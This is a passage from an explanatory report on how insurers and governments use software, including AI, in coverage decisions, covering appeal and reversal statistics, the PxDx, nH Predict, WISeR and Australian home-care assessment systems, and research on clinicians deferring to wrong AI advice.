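A Medicare Advantage insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid the independent review that automatically follows if it upholds one. Losing that review lowers the plan's star rating, a public score of its quality. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed rather than send them to independent review. The inspector general has offered an explanation more favorable to insurers, that plans review appeals more carefully because they know an outsider may check them. Either would help explain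 why, in 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces, neither of which has automatic independent review.

Two reports by the HHS Office of Inspector General use data from June 2024 to examine care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admission to skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two more intensive kinds of facility. The costs below are averages for a stay under traditional Medicare in 2023, which KFF takes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission.

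| Facility | Average cost of a stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers reversed a smaller share of denials for more expensive stays, which could mean they conceded appeals more readily when less money was at stake. Careless first reviews could also explain the 95% reversal rate for nursing facility requests, from which the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care. For rehabilitation facilities, the reversal rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Differences between their patients may account for part of that range, but the chance of winning an appeal seems to depend a good deal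 on which company decides it.

These are denials of admission. A patient like Mrs Dunn, whose insurer ends cover partway through a stay, is not in the table.

### Reversals by independent reviewers

An insurer may reverse its own decision for commercial reasons that an independent reviewer doesn't share. A reversal by an independent reviewer is therefore somewhat better evidence that the first decision was wrong, although the reviewer may have seen new documents, or the patient may have become sicker since that decision.

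The rates vary widely here too. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the review contractor for California's workers' compensation scheme, which pays to treat work injuries, received 201,037 applications in 2025 and issued 152,351 decisions. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the reviewers overturned 10.2% of treatment denials, down from 12.7% in 2024. In a study of external review in four states, described by KFF, reviewers overturned almost half of all denials but only 30% of those for cancer-related genetic tests.

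The low Californian reversal rate doesn't prove that workers' compensation insurers decide more accurately than Medicare Advantage plans. CWCI's *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, from an institute that studies the scheme, highlights the role of high-volume medical providers in driving disputes. If some providers contest nearly every refusal, they will send in many weak cases along with the strong ones, and the reversal rate will fall even if insurers make just as many mistakes. In Medicare Advantage, where people appeal only one denial in nine, they may be picking the cases they expect to win.

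California runs a separate independent review for health plan members whose plan has called a treatment medically unnecessary or experimental. If the patient wins, the plan must authorise the treatment, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*. The two schemes have different patients and rules, so the 10.2% cannot be used to estimate a patient's chance of overturning a health plan's decision.

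Few patients reach an outside reviewer unless their cases are sent there automatically. Marketplace patients took at least 5,881 denials to external review in 2024, about 4% of those that insurers had upheld on internal appeal.

### Why the figures cannot isolate AI

None of these rates separates denials that involved AI from the rest. The same total can include denials shaped by a learned model, a fixed rule, or a nurse with a checklist. High reversal rates also predate the recent spread of AI in insurance. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* found that insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed in 2014–16.

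The 2019 sample contained both human and software errors. In some denials of bills for care already given, reviewers had overlooked documents in the file. In another case, an insurer's payment system selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be out of network. The insurer found the mistake only when the investigators asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests. This was a programming error in a conventional system, and an appeal by the provider would have corrected only the bill being appealed.

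The report on nursing facilities comes closest to a comparison. The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that makes nH Predict, handled half of all admission requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%, barely more than the 95% for all appealed nursing facility denials. But the inspector general compared companies, which can differ in their patients, staff training and instructions as well as their software.

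A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Denial rates could then be compared for decisions made with and without the technology, but the comparison could still mislead. If an insurer lets software approve the easy requests and gives the hard ones to doctors, the doctors will deny a larger share, however good the software is. To measure the software's effect, researchers would need to compare similar requests decided with and without it, and re-review both groups whether or not anyone appealed.

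### Why few people appeal

Many patients do not know that they can appeal an insurer's decision to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had this legal right, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they did not. Among marketplace members, 34% knew of the right, compared with 58% of people with Medicare and 45% of those with Medicaid. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal of any kind.

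Denial letters should tell patients what to do, but some don't. When CMS audited Medicare Advantage contracts in 2015, it cited 45% of them for sending letters with incomplete or incorrect information. The inspector general warned that such letters could prevent a successful appeal. If Mrs Dunn's letter does not say which evidence the insurer found lacking, her family has to guess what to send.

Effort also matters, and a frail patient may accept whatever care is offered instead of appealing. Denials of care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five to six days on average. A family facing several more days of hospital charges might agree to care at home even if they think the denial is wrong. Illness and short deadlines probably stop other people from appealing, but it's unclear how many because the official counts don't record why someone didn't appeal.

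Some people who do not appeal have lost nothing. A doctor can correct a billing code and send a new claim. KFF notes that the original claim still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one. Other patients may accept the insurer's reasons or choose a different treatment.

Appeal rates vary with the type of coverage and the type of care. In 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of ambulance denials in 2022 but 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and supplies, a category that includes power wheelchairs and artificial legs. Yet 63.9% of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared with 26.3% of the ambulance appeals. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't show that the denials were sound, though the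 few equipment cases that people appealed may have been unusually strong.

It is harder to tell which individuals are least likely to appeal, because Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each contract with CMS. Those totals cannot show whether poorer patients, people with dementia or people who speak little English appeal less often than others. The inspector general's summary also gives no separate appeal rate for nursing home residents, although insurers denied 40% of these residents' requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024, compared with 11% for everyone else.

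## How has human review worked in deployed systems?

Appeal figures are counts of outcomes and don't show what a reviewer read before signing. Journalists, litigants and an Australian Senate committee have obtained more direct evidence about human review in four systems: Cigna's PxDx, the recovery predictor nH Predict, Medicare's WISeR pilot and Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool.

In each of the four systems, a person is supposed to check the software's output before the decision, and any appeal comes later. These systems supply some of the concrete detail that Mello and colleagues found lacking. All four drew public attention because people complained, so they can show how a check fails but not how often checks fail elsewhere.

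### PxDx: denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, built PxDx more than a decade ago to handle inexpensive claims. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, denying a claim in the ordinary way required a nurse and a doctor and could cost up to a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill without reviewing it. A team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, drew up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each one. If a claim paired a procedure with a diagnosis that was not on the list, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor at the company, to sign.

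PxDx is therefore a lookup table, a fixed rule and not a learned model.

The medical directors were qualified and had the formal authority to refuse. But according to former employees, they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney said that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

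A doctor could not have noticed an error in 1.2 seconds, but that does not prove the denials were wrong. Cigna may well have had no duty to pay a claim that does not match the list, and nobody has published a re-review of a sample of the denials.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland who had bone pain. The test confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna wrote to him that the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency, which would have been hard to diagnose without a test. He then requested an external review. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an independent doctor read the record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

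The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records, so lack of time does not explain that decision. The doctor's reasoning was wrong, and someone outside the company had to correct the mistake.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without anyone reading the file. In 2014, when the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it calculated that it would deny some 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, and a patient who owes that amount may not think it's worth months of letters.

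Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe the system as a way to reject claims unexamined. It also said that the reviews denied nobody care because they came after treatment, though patients could still face an unexpected bill. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, disputed that the system was meant to speed up payment, since Cigna had been paying these claims before it existed.

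ProPublica based its account on internal documents and statements from former employees, several of them anonymous, rather than on court findings. For example, former Cigna doctors said the figures in the company's spreadsheet counted denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Maryland's insurance regulator said only that if the doctors were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software", they would have difficulty complying with state law.

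### nH Predict: a dispute about who decided

Mrs Dunn's invented case is based on the allegations about nH Predict. In 2023 patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. Patients have also sued Humana over its use of the program.

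In its plan documents, UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records the company's position that the lawsuit starts from a "faulty premise" because UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. The court left that question for a later stage.

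The case is now narrower than the public argument about it, because federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract. The court will therefore ask whether the insurer kept its promise about who would decide. The plaintiffs could win without anyone determining whether 14 days was a sensible prediction for a patient like Mrs Dunn.

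The closest thing to an official finding is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny care after a hospital stay. According to the Minnesota court's summary of the report, UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but UnitedHealth adopted the contractor (naviHealth) and the program (nH Predict) together, and either could have raised the rate. UnitedHealth also gave the court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. If the Senate figure includes those facilities, part of the increase must have a cause other than nH Predict.

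Better evidence may come from UnitedHealth's own files. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over, among other things:

- documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- performance evaluations and pay records, back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who recommend what care patients get after hospital;
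- the savings that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on the program.

The personnel records are the most important evidence for judging the human review. A medical director may have full authority to extend Mrs Dunn's stay by a week and still hesitate if bosses measure directors by how closely their patients' stays match the program's prediction. The plaintiffs want to know whether anything like that happened, which is still unknown. No one outside the company can tell how often its doctors departed from the prediction.

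The court did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because it was not persuaded that these were relevant to whether UnitedHealth broke a promise about who decides. The plaintiffs may therefore learn very little about why the program gave any one of them a particular number of days, though they may learn a good deal about the people involved with it.

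The litigation is slow. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. In August the two sides were still arguing about damages. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance. The title page of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists eight named plaintiffs, three of them the estates of people who have died.

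### WISeR: reviewers whose employer earns more from refusals

In January 2026 CMS extended prior authorization to 13 kinds of treatment in six states under traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage. The six-year pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. A private company in each state uses AI to help assess the requests. A doctor may treat the patient without requesting authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

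CMS has reasons to want care reviewed. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, and some services have become very expensive. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that average spending on a skin substitute, a material for covering wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. The AI review pilot does not change what Medicare covers, and it excludes emergencies.

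CMS's rule on human review is stricter than those at many insurers. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), CMS requires appropriately licensed clinicians to make every recommendation not to pay. But CMS pays the companies doing the reviews a percentage of what Medicare saves when they prevent care they judge wasteful or inappropriate, so the clinician works for a firm that earns money only when she refuses.

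The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for records of the pilot. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September with *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) and more than 800 others in October with *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). EFF opposes this use of AI, but much of what it published is CMS's own contracts, guides and status reports.

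Those records include the payment terms. CMS cuts a company's payment for a low quality score, which covers timeliness and accuracy, but EFF found that the cut is only 5 to 10%. A company also earns nothing for a refusal that an appeal reverses. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, puts the companies' share of the savings at up to 25%. It also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

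Suppose a company receives 25% and refuses a treatment that would have cost Medicare $1,000. It earns $250, or at least $225 with a poor quality score. If the refusal was wrong and the doctor wins an appeal, the company loses the fee. But if only one in ten wrong refusals is overturned, the company keeps nine-tenths of its fees from wrong refusals, so the penalties reduce the profit from mistakes but don't eliminate it. These incentives may not reach the clinicians who review requests, and EFF does not report that individual reviewers earn more by refusing.

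Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, refused more than it approved. Virtix may have been too strict, or doctors there may have requested a lot of unnecessary treatment. Only a random re-review like the inspector general's could show which.

Ohio's company, Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Comparing early refusal rates between states would therefore be a poor way to judge how carefully anyone reviewed requests.

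The measured failures are delays. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Procedures that doctors used to complete within two weeks now take four to eight weeks, according to a Washington State Hospital Association report cited by the Office of Senator Cantwell (2026). CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan because the company had missed the 72-hour limit. Parker Poe notes that CMS's findings concerned Virtix's operations, not the accuracy of its AI. By the end of March, CMS had requested information or a corrective plan from at least four of the six companies, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

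Enforcing a deadline is right for patients in pain, but it doesn't show whether clinicians review cases well. A company that is behind can meet the 72-hour rule by hiring more reviewers or by having each one spend less time on a case. CMS has not published how long reviewers spend on a refusal or how often they disagree with the software.

Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, told CBS News that the aim is to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care" (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that CMS has also said it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

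The pilot has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the decline may also come from doctors who stopped requesting approval, which leaves their patients with no refusal to appeal.

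The sources do not make fully clear what a patient can do about a refusal. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, by health economists who have studied prior authorization, explains that the patient goes without the treatment unless the provider appeals and wins. EFF's account of the payment terms also assumes that appeals exist. Neither source distinguishes appealing the refused request from appealing an unpaid bill, which is possible only if the doctor treats the patient despite the refusal. If only the bill can be appealed, somebody has to risk the cost of the treatment first, and a patient who cannot take that risk depends on the doctor resubmitting the request to the company that refused it.

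A veteran in Washington State with back pain so severe that he could not walk waited three weeks for a refusal and four more for an approval, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. An appeal that took longer than that would have been of limited use to him. The stakes may also rise, because a June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services that CMS might add to the pilot. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to end the pilot.

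### The Integrated Assessment Tool: a reviewer without authority

Australia's home-care assessors have much more time than Cigna's doctors. An interview with an older person who has complex needs can last three hours. But neither the assessor nor the delegate, the official who approves the assessment, can change the funding level that the Integrated Assessment Tool calculates from the answers.

At a Senate hearing in 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for. Julia Atkinson of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing answered that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by making sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. The rules then determine the funding level.

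The delegate's check can detect incorrect answers, but not cases where correct answers produce the wrong result. An assessor who thinks the level is too low can raise it only by recording something untrue.

Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm does not use them. Atkinson said that including them was "not practical". After the tool has fixed the amount of funding, the assessor uses the notes to help write a support plan, which sets out how the person might use the money. If a person's difficulty does not fit any question on the form, describing it in the notes will not change their level of care or place in the queue. About a quarter of assessments take place by telephone, where the assessor cannot see how the person moves around the house, and no one is allowed to correct the output if the resulting answers are wrong.

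The department argues that removing discretion makes assessments more consistent. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20 to 25% of home-care packages nationally were at level four, then the highest, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

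The regional gap is a serious argument for a fixed rule. Regional differences in frailty are unlikely to fully explain a gap that large, and an older person shouldn't get less help because their assessor was strict. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also leave funds unspent because they cannot find a provider. A fixed rule removes the differences between assessors, but it repeats the same error for everyone whose circumstances it handles badly. The department could have kept most of the consistency by letting assessors override the rule with written reasons and checking how often each one did so.

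According to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, one criticism of the rule itself is that the tool combines 11 separately validated measures, whose errors compound when the measures are used together. Evidence that each measure works therefore doesn't establish that the tool works as a whole. If each measure were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. The real share could be higher or lower because errors may be correlated, and many errors would be too small to change anyone's level.

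The early trials tested a different version of the tool from the one now in use. In a small trial in 2022, assessors tried it with actors playing older people, and they could override its result. Assessors also told the department they valued the free-text notes. The government decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget.

Between the start of the new home-care programme and the hearing, the department registered around 800 requests for internal review of assessment decisions. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24 (13%). Medicare Advantage insurers reversed a far higher share of appealed denials in 2024, 81%, but the difference is weak evidence about which country's first decisions were better. The Australian reviewers can correct only the inputs, so they may have thought some of the 157 unchanged decisions were wrong. The cases finalised first may also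 have been the simple ones. The original decision stands if the reviewer has not answered within 90 days, so some of the remaining requests may have failed without anyone deciding them.

The department could not tell the senators how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. Such challenges would be the easiest way to learn that a rule is going wrong, because delegates already look at every case and are best placed to notice.

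When newspapers reported cases of frail people placed on low levels, the department answered that the algorithm first "relies on assessors documenting their advice" and that assessors still use their clinical judgement to complete the tool. Monique Ryan, a member of parliament quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, replied that the output could be entirely wrong even if the input was right. Her objection seems correct, because the complaint was about the rule that assigns levels and the department's answer addresses only bad data.

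Official criticism grew during 2026. In April the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the features of the programme that were "all too often accelerating decline" in the people it should help stay at home. The department has only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation to let officials replace a result. The review route planned for January 2027 could restore part of that power if its staff are allowed to set the calculated level aside and if "exceptional circumstances" covers more than a handful of diagnoses.

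### The missing condition in each system

| System | Kind of software | What the human reviewer lacked | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx | Fixed list | Time | Internal documents and former employees' accounts; Cigna disputes the description |
| nH Predict | Predictive program | Independence from the prediction | Allegation only; the court had not ruled on it by August 2026 |
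| WISeR | AI tools that differ by company | Freedom from financial pressure | CMS's records confirm the payment terms; nobody has measured their effect on clinicians |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | Fixed rules | Authority | The law forbids overrides, and officials confirmed this to the Senate |

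## Why do reviewers tend to agree with the machine?

Reviewers can approve a wrong assessment even when they have the time that Cigna's doctors lacked and the authority that Australia's assessors lack. In experiments, doctors have followed wrong advice from software, including some who had already reached the right answer on their own. These doctors had minutes to spend on each case, full control over the final answer and no money at stake.

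### How a reviewer comes to agree

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may overlook signs of an error or believe that the system judges better than they do. Reviewers may also stop looking when the software flags nothing, and so miss an error. Research summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

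Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it doesn't require trust in the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants read the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and they stayed close to it. Suppose a doctor would give Mrs Dunn 25 days after reading only her notes. If the doctor sees the software's prediction of 14 first, 18 may seem generous.

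A reviewer with an answer in mind may also read the file to confirm it. Mrs Dunn's notes might record that she walked the length of the corridor on day 11. A doctor checking whether she was ready to leave could stop there and never read about her fall on day 12. The doctor's reasons for supporting the denial would all be true but would leave out the fall. Most experiments record reviewers' answers but not how they read the file, so the evidence for this is largely indirect.

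Disagreeing can also carry more personal risk than agreeing. The law does not clearly favour either choice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a doctor may be liable either for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a correct one. Any imbalance probably comes from the workplace. A doctor who upholds a denial may only have to sign it, but one who reverses it may have to write reasons and defend the cost. A wrongly upheld denial usually comes to light only if the patient takes the case further. The experiments below cannot measure this pressure because nobody's job was at stake in them.

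Fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads weaken vigilance. The closest experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested time pressure instead. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those with correct advice, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher than 7%. The sample was too small to support more than a description, and no experiment has tested anything like the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a PxDx denial.

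A reviewer who relies on software for long enough may lose the skill needed to catch its mistakes. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where 19 experienced doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, and nobody has shown that the drop lasts or that people who review files lose skill in the same way.

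### Trials with wrong advice from language models

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial to measure how far doctors defer to advice from a language model. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's own recommendations, and the other half received recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

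*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was 18.3 points for naming the correct diagnosis first.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same quality of advice. If all the harm occurred in the other three, the chance of naming the right diagnosis in those cases dropped by about 37 percentage points. The averages also include doctors who didn't use the model, since only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

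The trial compared doctors who received bad AI advice with doctors who received mostly good AI advice, and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the good advice helped the comparison group, and the trial doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical guidelines or a textbook, and could then change their own answer. The model produced the errors itself.

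The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times.

The outcome in those 48 cases depended heavily on how the physician judged the cited passages. Physicians resisted the model's wrong answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no passage supported it, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. A passage about the right disease could seem to prove the answer without actually doing so.

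These are small numbers, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Those already persuaded by the answer may have rated the passages more favorably, in which case the citations did not change their minds. But the result is evidence against the idea that doctors simply obey the model. They also rejected its correct advice in more than a third of the cases where they had been wrong, so some of them anchored on their own first answer.

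### Earlier studies of mammograms and X-rays

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research on detection software that predates language models, in which incorrect prompts from the software led image readers to miss cancers they had found without it.

The best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, involved 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that readers classified correctly fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong:

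| Experience of the readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Sánchez warns against applying the figures to ordinary screening, because real software is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and the readings did not affect any patients.

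In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Insurance reviewers could likewise miss a document, such as the note about Mrs Dunn's fall, if a software summary leaves it out.

In another experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice about chest X-rays. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. This suggests that much of what looks like automation bias is deference to advice in general, and a reviewer may defer to a colleague for the same reasons.

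Later studies also measured the benefits of good advice, which makes the older findings look less bleak. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. A system can help its users overall and still make its remaining errors harder for them to catch. People who appeal may well have received one of those errors, in which case the average benefit does little for them.

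Doctors also do not copy everything they are given. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying. However, the analysis did not test how doctors respond to planted errors, so it does not show whether they would have caught a mistake.

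### Do explanations, training or warnings help?

An explanation should let a reviewer check how the software reached its answer. Whether it helps seems to depend on its form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, errors included, in one of three formats.

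| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list made radiologists less likely to consider diagnoses that were not on it. They credit the step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with that reasoning as with hardly any explanation, though less often than with the list. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making correct advice more convincing.

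Part of the gain may also come from more accurate advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. But that analysis is inconclusive because it left out many of the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

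Other studies are less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an image that highlighted the areas behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

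One reason for such results, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the prediction, and different methods can contradict each other about the same case. An insurer's reviewer may read that the software relied on "good mobility scores", which is plausible but may not be what drove the prediction.

The value of training is unknown. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken a 20-hour course, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

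Warnings have done better in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 AI-trained doctors each assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

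The researchers tested both warnings together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. They produced the ratings by averaging the judgements of three other language models, which works only if those models detect the error. None of them would detect a fall missing from the record. A green light on a wrong answer might even make a reviewer less careful, as the seemingly supportive citations may have done in Chanda and colleagues' study.

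### Does requiring human oversight make matters worse?

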